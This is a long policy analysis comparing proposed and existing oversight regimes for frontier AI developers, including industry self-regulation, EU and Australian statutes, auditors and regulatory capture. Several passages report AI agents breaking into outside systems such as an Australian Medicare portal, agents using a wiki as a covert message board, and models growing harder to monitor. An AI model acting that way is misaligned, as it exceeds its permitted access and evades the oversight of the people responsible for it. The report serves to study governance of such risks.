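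Random assignment would remove the main reason for an auditor to please a developer and help new auditors get work without first building relationships at a laboratory. Anthropic's framework also suggests random assignment, but only as an option. The White House Accord lets each company choose its external auditor, and SAFA's founders would themselves set the qualifications for auditors.

A clearinghouse would still need enough auditors to choose from. The trade associations that opposed AB 1405 in 2025 called the market for AI audits "virtually non-existent", and few organizations can yet examine a frontier laboratory in depth. If only three firms qualified, each would expect to audit the same developers again and might hope to work for them between audits. Central funding could increase the number of auditors, but it would have to last long enough for people to build careers in auditing.

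Garcia and Siegel Singh want the government to oversee private auditors partly because they expect the government's own experts to be less independent after *Trump v. Slaughter*. However, whoever controlled the clearinghouse could influence which auditor each company was assigned. A published lottery would be harder to manipulate than an official's judgment of the best match.

Opt-in fees are the weakest part of the plan, because developers that expect a bad report have the most reason not to opt in. Illinois has already made the audit compulsory. Before the first audits begin in 2028, its legislature could also require developers to pay into a common fund and let the state choose auditors by lot.

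## Statutory AI oversight in the European Union and Australia

The European Union passed a law on AI in 2024 and then asked developers to help write the detailed rules. Australia announced its own regulator in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website. In both places the authority comes from government, although developers can influence how it is used.

### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

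The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Any company that puts such a model on the European market (a "provider") must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the same figure Anthropic's framework uses, poses a "systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, providers of these models must also run state-of-the-art evaluations, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

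The Act does not specify what makes an evaluation good enough, leaving such details to a voluntary code of practice. A provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show compliance in another way. If the code had been late or inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Thomas wants an American supervising agency to have a similar power.

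The finished code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a provider to write a safety framework and to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of its release. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days after the provider learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. But the provider does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model, and it decides how much risk is acceptable, although it has to justify the decision.

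### How the experts drafted the code

The AI Office invited developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, civil-society groups and academics to take part. Drafting began on September 30, 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text; Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The experts published three drafts before the final version of July 10, 2025. A closing message to participants, reproduced by the picture-industry association CEPIC, listed more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses to the drafts.

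Providers also attended separate workshops with the chairs. The Act gives them a special role. It lets the AI Office invite them to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics may "support the process".

The second draft, of December 2024, included key performance indicators that would have given the AI Office specific measures of whether a company was keeping its commitments. The third draft, of March 2025, dropped them and strengthened the reporting requirements instead, according to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that Meta had attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The timing does not prove that Meta or the US government caused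 the change. The chairs may have decided that the field had too few agreed measurements to set fixed indicators yet.

The third draft also made it optional for providers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which the second draft would have required. Trade groups had wanted a narrower list of risks, while some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were rewriting it. The final code lists four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also tells providers to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, which restores part of what the critics had lost.

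The trade association CCIA Europe objected to outside risk assessments, but the final code requires independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the first signatories. Anthropic also signed. Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

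### Did providers have privileged access?

In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting of the EU's AI code, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI as companies the groups thought had been favored. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

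The campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups claimed that the Commission had failed to respond when they raised the matter.

The Commission had defended the separate workshops when it announced them, saying that providers were the code's main addressees and that the other participants would receive minutes. The first point is a good reason to consult providers closely, because they know which tests are practical and what the tests cost, but a weaker reason to meet a few of them near the end, when others have little time to respond. The public record is also hard to obtain. In February 2026, the Commission asked someone who had requested documents about the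 drafting to narrow the request to 15 of them, according to correspondence on AsktheEU.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this is good evidence that the industry tried to influence the code but incomplete evidence of capture. The industry had wanted a narrower list, and the drafters weakened the provision on discrimination. However, the drafters later restored part of the protection and kept the outside evaluations. Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima is a much clearer case of capture.

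### What the Commission can do

The Commission's power to enforce the duties on model providers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers:

- The Commission can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require the provider to give access.
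- It can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.
- It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose fines for misleading answers and for refusing access to a model.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under procedural rules that took effect on August 10, a company can reply to the Commission's preliminary findings and see the evidence in its file. It can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

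The Commission usually holds a "structured dialogue" before it issues an order, and the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical talks with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Informal talks can fix problems quickly, but outsiders can't see what officials asked a company to do or whether they accepted too little.

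### The first four months

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, asking leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor released models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

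The summer's break-ins soon became the main subject. On September 7 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay". Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company publicly acknowledged it, and that the Commission would not say when it received the report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported on time. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

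OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their agents' break-ins. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On November 6 the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

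Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and said that investigations could follow, although Euronews called these inquiries an investigation. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, an order to change a model or a recall. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to finish a case against two large companies, so the lack of these measures does not yet show that the Commission is unwilling to use its stronger powers.

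The Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market may also limit them. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that it puts the laboratories' tests out of reach. In response, the Commission could cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. If the lawyers are right, the Act could require a company to control a model once Europeans can buy it but not during testing, which is when the agents escaped. Amodei's November outline avoids this problem by covering training and internal use.

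### What the law adds to the code

Meta's refusal to sign the code shows most clearly what the statute adds. Meta could stay out of SAFA without any obligation to it. In Europe it can reject the code, but it must still meet the Act's requirements for any model they cover, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. When a company's voluntary answers are inadequate, the law also gives the AI Office an alternative to asking again, which is all CAISI can do. Developers influenced the code, but a public body had to approve it, and the Act requires the AI Office to encourage its revision as standards develop.

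Developers still have considerable influence over how the rules work in practice. They run most of the tests, propose the level of risk they consider acceptable and know more about their models than officials do. Three European nonprofits, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, pointed out in a November open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to develop the ability to independently check claims about computing power and test results (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

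The European Commission's AI Office is too small to repeat every test at every laboratory. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of outside experts, whose declarations of interest the Commission publishes, and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their help makes it easier for the office to question a company's account.

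The public also has fewer ways to start a case than companies do. The AI Office's general complaints tool excludes the duties on model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company that builds a product on another company's model can file a formal complaint about those duties, and employees can report anonymously. Someone harmed by a model can write to the office but has no equivalent formal channel. Extending the complaints tool to cover those duties would be a simple improvement.

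### Australia and the Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent took information without permission from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent ran on a prototype model still in training. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the agent accessed public and non-public files, and the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories. The information was not sensitive personal data, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor.

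OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI apologized for the breach and its slow response. The delay is more worrying than the stolen statistics, because until the government knew about the intrusion, it could not look for further damage or warn anyone else.

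The Australian government ordered a rapid review, led by the prime minister's department. On November 10 it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it withheld the full report, apparently for national-security reasons. The review asked the government to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, when a model behaves against its developer's intentions or an agent breaks into a computer system. It also suggested making it a criminal offense for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

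On the same day, Albanese announced that the government would legislate safety rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls during development and deployment;
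2. identify and manage serious risks;
3. allow independent evaluation of their models;
4. notify the government of incidents rapidly;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to new standards as the technology changes.

The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", while the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Information Age reports that the institute would also carry out the independent assessments. Separating testing from enforcement could help both, since a company may speak more openly to engineers who cannot fine it. But the institute belongs to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which also promotes Australian industry, and OpenAI is involved in building a large data center outside Sydney. The government has not explained how it would protect the institute's findings from pressure by a minister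 who wanted the investment.

Albanese exaggerated in calling Australia a "first mover", since the EU's duties on model providers had applied for more than a year. Australia's plan may be stricter in one respect, because it explicitly covers security during development, and whether the European law does is disputed. But the announcement does not mention approval before release or a power to withdraw a dangerous model. Fines alone might not stop a company that expected a release to earn more than the fine.

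The government has not yet defined a frontier company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, and it has not set a reporting deadline, the size of the penalties or a starting date. It also has to decide whether it could use a company's incident report against that company. The review recommended exploring limits on such use. Limits would encourage companies to report near misses, as similar protection does for pilots, but if they were too broad, a company could escape punishment by reporting its own negligence.

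The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models and investigate incidents. Many such people work for the developers, which will also be able to comment when the government consults on the law. Australia could learn from Europe's experience by publishing the minutes of its meetings with developers and giving everyone else time to respond before it settles the definitions.

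## The arguments about legitimacy, tested on every design

The seven questions from the opening section now have answers for every design, though some answers are incomplete. The row for FARO covers both Google's paper and Hassabis's essay.

| Design | Who authorized it? | Who writes the rules? | Who pays? | Who staffs it? | What can it stop? | Who can overrule it? | What can the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
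| FARO | Nobody yet | Companies write their own frameworks, and the FARO adopts technical standards. | The industry | Specialists on market salaries | Google names no penalties. Hassabis would eventually keep a failed model off the US market. | A federal agency | Company frameworks, but not audit reports |
| SAFA | Three laboratories | The laboratories | Not announced | Not announced | Nothing by force | Nobody outside, on present reports | Not announced |
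| White House Accord | Six companies and the president signed it. | Each company | Each company | The company's own team and board, and an auditor it hires | Whatever the company chooses to stop | The company | The pledge and its deadlines |
| Anthropic's agency | Congress would | Congress sets duties, and companies write frameworks. | Undecided for evaluators | Officials, with private evaluators | Deployment. The November outline adds training and internal use. | Courts, and the president through dismissals | Redacted risk reports and evaluators' reviews |
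| Licensed auditors | State legislatures | Mostly the audited company, in Illinois | The audited company | Private firms | Nothing directly | Courts, if the state sues | A summary of each audit, in Illinois |
| EU regime | The EU's legislature | Legislators wrote the duties, and experts wrote the code with providers' advice. | The EU budget | Officials and outside experts | Any covered model on the European market | EU courts | The Act, the code and training-data summaries |
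| FINRA | Congress | FINRA, with SEC approval | Member firms, by formula | Its own employees, with industry panelists | A firm's or broker's business | The SEC and the courts | Rules, penalties and brokers' records |
| FAA | Congress | The FAA | Taxpayers and air travelers, while manufacturers pay their own delegated staff | Officials and manufacturers' employees | A design, a delivery or a whole fleet | Courts, and the president through dismissals | Rules, safety orders and accident reports |
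| NRC with INPO | Congress created the NRC, and utilities founded INPO. | Each writes its own. | The utilities, for both | Officials at the NRC, utility engineers at INPO | The NRC can close a reactor. INPO can only press. | Courts and the president for the NRC, utilities for INPO | Most NRC inspection reports, but no INPO ratings |

The AI proposals are vaguest about money and appeals, which the laws behind the older regulators settle in detail. A gap in one column need not ruin a design. The NRC's published reports, for example, partly make up for INPO's secrecy. Critics of industry-designed oversight think many of the gaps exist because of who designed it, and they make four main arguments.

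### The public never authorized it

A body that sets the acceptable level of danger does so for everyone the danger could reach. People who bear a risk should have some say, at least through their representatives, in who sets its limit. The public had no say in SAFA or in Google's design for FARO, so on this argument neither has any right to set that limit.

Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* makes much the same case. Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's auditor law, says that choosing which risks to accept is a question of values. It argues that if industry regulates itself, companies end up "choosing values for the rest of us", and that only government can correct this. Fathom still wants private firms to do the technical work, though it has an interest in promoting that arrangement.

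The best reply is that, without SAFA, each laboratory already decides alone whether a model is safe enough to release, and nobody voted for that either. A company doesn't need public permission to be more careful than the law requires, and the same is true of three companies that submit to a common audit.

This argument holds for SAFA and the Accord only as long as they add restrictions and other institutions don't rely on them to relax restrictions. If a court excused a developer because SAFA had approved its model, or a legislature dropped a bill because the Accord existed, the laboratories would be setting the limit for people who never agreed to it.

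FARO's legitimacy depends on how it is created. If Congress passed a law creating it, elected representatives would have authorized it, even if Google had drafted the whole bill, and they could repeal the law. An executive order would give FARO less authority, because the next president could revoke the order.

Even a proper statute may leave the developer to make the important choice of how much risk is acceptable. In both the EU and Illinois, voters' representatives authorized the system, but the company still makes that choice first. The European Commission can at least reject the company's choice.

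### Whom people trust

Polls give some idea of which kind of regulator the public would accept, though they cannot authorize one. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 67 percent of American adults lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in the same survey of 5,119 people, 59 percent distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly.

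Between the surveys, the share of Republicans without confidence in the government fell from 70 to 61 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 percent. The most likely explanation is the change of president. If so, a regulator that the president controls will probably always lack the trust of many people in the other party.

People who distrust the government still want it to act. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 percent want more regulation and 12 percent want less. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that people would most trust independent experts from outside both government and industry to regulate AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72 percent wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

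This is weaker evidence of support for licensed auditors or METR than it appears, because "independent experts" is an easy answer to like. It leaves out who would choose the experts, who would pay them and what would happen if a company ignored them.

Two other polls suggest that the public would accept a mixture of company and government regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, found that people tended not to expect companies to manage AI responsibly alone and thought companies and government should share the job. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, from May, 54 percent of voters gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI and 51 percent gave it to the federal government, a difference within the poll's margin of error. The question also asked about responsibility rather than trust,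 and voters may hold companies responsible for the safety of AI without wanting them to inspect themselves.

### Dependence on industry money and knowledge

The second argument, about capture, is that a regulator that needs the industry's money and knowledge will come to depend on the industry. This dependence will then affect the regulator's decisions and leave the public worse off.

The first step is hard to dispute for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, explains that capture is most likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

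There is less evidence that dependence has already changed AI policy. The most careful interviews are in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each person a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

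Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13, influence on academic research in 10, and companies' control over what they disclose in 9. Wagner's problem of agencies overwhelmed by technical material came up in only one. One way companies set the agenda was by publishing their own safety practices, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which officials then took as the starting point for rules. SAFA would do this on a larger scale.

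Most of the interviewees did not think American policy was already captured, and none thought companies were then seeking capture through the structure of regulatory institutions. This is weak reassurance now, because the interviews took place more than two years before Google proposed FARO. The sample was also small, and interviews are better evidence of what informed people believe than of what caused a policy.

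*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a broader 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The instances often came with a justification, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation.

The number is less alarming than it sounds, because the list includes public complaints about unfair rules and exaggerated claims for a product, which may not change any policy. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their list is still useful as a set of warning signs. One of the mechanisms is a consortium that sets standards without involving the other people affected, which would describe SAFA if it went ahead as the press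 has reported.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to federal agencies in 40 proceedings on AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, contrary to what the industry's critics might expect.

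But a company that can meet officials in private has less need of citations, and being cited is not the same as having influence. Tran and colleagues point to earlier research in which businesses had more effect than others on final rules. Their own study does suggest that an open comment process gives a regulator a second source of evidence. The SEC runs such a process for FINRA's rules, but no account of SAFA mentions one.

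*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends private regulation with the good point that a central government regulator can be captured too, and by many more interests. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and banks, who could all lobby an agency to hold it back. The FAA was publicly funded and still did not know what Boeing had done to the 737 MAX. However, rival interests can also expose the weaknesses in one another's claims. On many questions, SAFA's three founders would have similar interests and nobody with a vote would oppose them.

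The danger also depends on whether a company can withdraw what the regulator needs. Reactor owners pay for the NRC but cannot cut its budget when it closes a plant. A founder of SAFA could presumably stop paying. A developer in Illinois can replace its auditor, and the same arrangement produced false reports in Gujarat. FARO would be much safer if Congress set its fees and gave it a right to see models. The argument from capture is therefore strongest against the Accord and SAFA, where companies could withhold both money and access. It is weaker against the EU regime, which depends on companies mainly for knowledge.

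### Whether the rules favor the companies that wrote them

The third argument, which underlies Cohere's complaint about a cartel, is that a company helping to write the rules can use them to raise its rivals' costs.

Supporters of the designs reply that the rules would apply only to companies that can afford them. An economist told Wei and colleagues that barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Market competition came up in only three of their interviews. Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors.

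One interviewee's reason, given in 2024, was that developers had yet to turn their models into successful products. That no longer holds, because developers now have large businesses to protect. The cost of training is also no barrier to a company that finds a cheaper method or modifies someone else's open-weight model.

The same standard can be weak and still keep competitors out. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to copy its existing practices, so that it spends nothing more while competitors have to reach its level. If a standard required a 200-page risk report in the format the founding companies already use, those companies would do nothing new, a smaller rival would have to hire a team, and no model would become safer. A fair test of any rule from SAFA or FARO is whether the companies that wrote it have to change what they do.

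By that test, the designs differ less than one would expect. Google's and Anthropic's proposals both start from the companies' existing practices, although the waiting period and mandatory audits Anthropic proposes would constrain Anthropic too. The EU did better, since Meta disliked the result enough to refuse to sign it.

The companies do not all want the same thing, which offers some protection. But Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang reportedly helped to stall the federal regulator, the version with a public supervisor. That left SAFA, which their rivals would control more completely.

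### Whether a voluntary body keeps the law away

Critics also fear that a private body will replace legislation. This objection holds only if the body reduces the pressure for a law that had a real chance of passing and would have been better than the body.

The chemical industry provides some support for the first step. Its Responsible Care program began after the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, describes the view that companies acted quickly to avoid "an avalanche of regulation". Avoiding regulation was at least part of the motive, but that doesn't show that the program prevented a law.

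In the American case, the second step is the weakest. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law before the laboratories began planning SAFA, and the White House had set its own plan aside. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* had argued that a self-regulatory model might be politically acceptable in Washington, where a strong new agency was not, but even the supervised self-regulator stalled. One can't blame SAFA for displacing a law that nobody was about to pass, but this could change after January 2027, when the new Congress takes up the subject.

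Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, thinks that legislators are more willing to require a practice once companies have voluntarily shown that it works. He writes that early airlines adopted standards through their industry associations, and that these standards later became the basis for FAA rules. Gadinis goes further and claims that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own system of governance "almost intact". That overstates the similarity, because no company's internal procedure lets an outsider fine it 3 percent of its revenue or recall its model.

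Both histories suggest that a voluntary scheme can provide the content of a law, which a legislature then makes binding. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) do not want Congress to wait for such a scheme. They reject both exclusive self-regulation and strict approval before release, and want legislation that gives civil society and affected people a voice.

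Displacement is easiest to recognize when a proposal openly includes a ban on state laws or immunity from lawsuits. Anthropic opposes a weak federal law that would override the states, and Pielemeier and colleagues find that Google's plan takes no explicit position. The first version of California's auditor bill included a liability shield that threatened to displace existing law, but the final version has no such shield. SAFA has reportedly asked for neither protection, but its founders' conduct in the next Congress will be better evidence than anything they say about it now. If they oppose a strong bill by arguing that SAFA already does the job, they will show that the critics were right.

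### Expertise and speed

The main argument for letting developers design their own oversight is practical: only they understand the models well enough, and an imperfect body this year is better than a good one in five years.

The claim about expertise is too strong. According to Gadinis, Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. METR spent a month last spring with unreleased models from four laboratories at once. Outsiders can therefore do serious work when companies let them in. They mainly lack a right of entry, money and enough people. An industry-funded body could supply the money and people, but a law could supply those as well as the right of entry.

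Developers are also the best people to ask how hard to push a model in a test, or whether a safeguard will slow it down. But they have no special knowledge of how much risk of an epidemic the public should accept in return for a better model. A regulator can be designed to use their expertise on technical questions without letting them decide how much risk is acceptable.

The argument about time is stronger. AI agents have already broken into other organizations' systems, and passing even a good statute, hiring staff to enforce it and defending it in court would take years. A joint body could start work immediately on what a Lawfare essay calls a collective action problem, in which a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

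It could also appear to help while doing nothing. Whether an imperfect body is better than none depends on its flaws, and the chemical industry has experience with one that SAFA may share.

### Self-regulation without sanctions

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and people did not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, created the Responsible Care program in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes that covered more than 100 practices.

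The codes resembled the safety frameworks of AI laboratories. They required each company to have a program for reducing pollution but let it decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association, and no outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so for failing to follow the codes.

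King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. Using the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, they followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. Each chemical's weight was the inverse of the smallest accidental release that a company must report as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

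They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit in a given year, and subtracted this from what it did emit:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive number meant the facility was dirtier than similar ones. The researchers averaged these numbers for each company to compare how fast members and non-members improved.

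The members tended to be large and well known, but also dirtier than other companies in the same line of business. In the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that controls for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because that method relies mainly on companies that join or leave, and few did. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse, but they found no evidence that it made them better.

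Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and its rate of improvement rose after the program began, but this faster progress came from companies outside the program. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined.

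They favor opportunism as the explanation. Membership protected careless companies, which could point to the codes after an accident and which outsiders could not easily tell from careful ones. They contrast this with INPO, which could rely on the NRC and twice reported its findings on a plant to the agency. They conclude that self-regulation may need explicit penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and are independent enough to punish it.

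With only three laboratories, SAFA could watch its members more closely than an association of 180 can, and each founder would have more at stake in its reputation. But it would share the program's main weakness if it had no outside check and no real penalty. So would the Accord, in which every company sets its own controls. Under FARO or Anthropic's plan, a public agency could at least impose the missing penalties, if Congress gave it the staff to be well informed.

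Chemical Processing reports that Responsible Care eventually adopted mandatory compliance and auditing, which shows that a weak body can grow stronger. But the change took more than a decade, a long time in AI. A body that starts early and imperfect should therefore publish enough data from the beginning for outsiders to check whether its members behave better than other companies.

### Helping to design a regulator and controlling it

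Most of these arguments are about who controls the rules, yet critics often direct them at industry's role in writing the rules. An industry can help write rules without controlling them afterwards. Investment bankers helped to shape the system that became FINRA, and AI companies advised on the European code, but neither group can now change the rules by itself. The accounting standards board that Gadinis recommends as a model is another example.

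How much control companies have depends on whether they can, without anyone else's consent, rewrite a rule, dismiss the people in charge, withhold money or evidence, or leave. Under the Accord, each company can do all of these things. SAFA's founders could together do most of them unless they gave outsiders votes, and any founder could leave on its own. A statute for FARO could stop companies from leaving or withholding money, but they would still control FARO if they held a majority on its board.

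Anthropic would have no seat on the agency it proposes, and in that sense would not control it. But one of the proposal's optional restrictions would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of a risk, which would give companies considerable power over the evidence. Boeing had no formal authority over the FAA either, yet it decided much of what the agency learned about the 737 MAX.

Who writes a proposal still matters, because the first draft often determines who may change the later ones. If an industry's proposal doesn't specify the board's composition or the right of appeal, a legislature should start with those provisions. But it shouldn't reject a good provision because a laboratory thought of it. Anthropic, for example, suggested assigning evaluators at random, which would limit its influence over its own audits.

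### Two weeks before release

Suppose a developer is two weeks from releasing a model. In four of 50 attempts in the developer's own test, the model helps an untrained volunteer past a problem that usually stops beginners from making a dangerous pathogen. The previous model failed in all 50 of its attempts.

The test results are largely inconclusive. If the two models were equally capable, all four successes would come from the new one by chance about six times in 100. The new model's true success rate could plausibly be from 3 to 19 percent. The company's biologists disagree about whether the test resembles a real attempt. In its safety framework, the company promises a delay if a model gives "significant" help, and the chief executive decides that this result does not meet that standard.

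**The Accord and SAFA.** Under the Accord, the company's internal team should find out and tell the board committee. The outside auditor might see the result at its next review. Only the board could stop the release. The company would have no reason to appeal its own decision, and it would not have to tell the public anything. SAFA might have a common standard for what counts as significant help, which would be an improvement. But its planners have not decided whether it would run tests, and a bad test result might not count as an incident that a member must report. If the company went ahead, SAFA could probably do no more than expel it.

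The federal government might learn of the problem separately, through the company's voluntary agreement with CAISI. CAISI could not delay the model, though the Commerce Department might impose export controls, as it did on Anthropic's models in June.

**FARO.** Google's version would require the company to certify that it had followed its framework. Since the framework does not define "significant", the chief executive could sign honestly. FARO might not hear about the four successes until the annual audit, and the public might never hear about them. Hassabis's version is much better suited to this case, because the body could already have had the model for two weeks and could repeat the test with more volunteers. At first it could only advise the company, but once passing became compulsory it could keep the model off the market. Hassabis does not explain who would decide a borderline result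 or hear the company's appeal.

**Anthropic's agency.** The developer would have to discuss the danger in a published report, and an independent evaluator would eventually read the full version and say publicly whether it agreed. An evaluator working inside the laboratory, as METR now does at Anthropic, might hear about the danger within days. The June framework would let the company release the model before an outside evaluation. The agency could act if the company's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk, but if the evaluator could say only "possibly", the agency might have no grounds to act. The company could appeal quickly or make the agency go to court. The November outline would let the government block the release, although Amodei has not yet said how certain the government would have to be.

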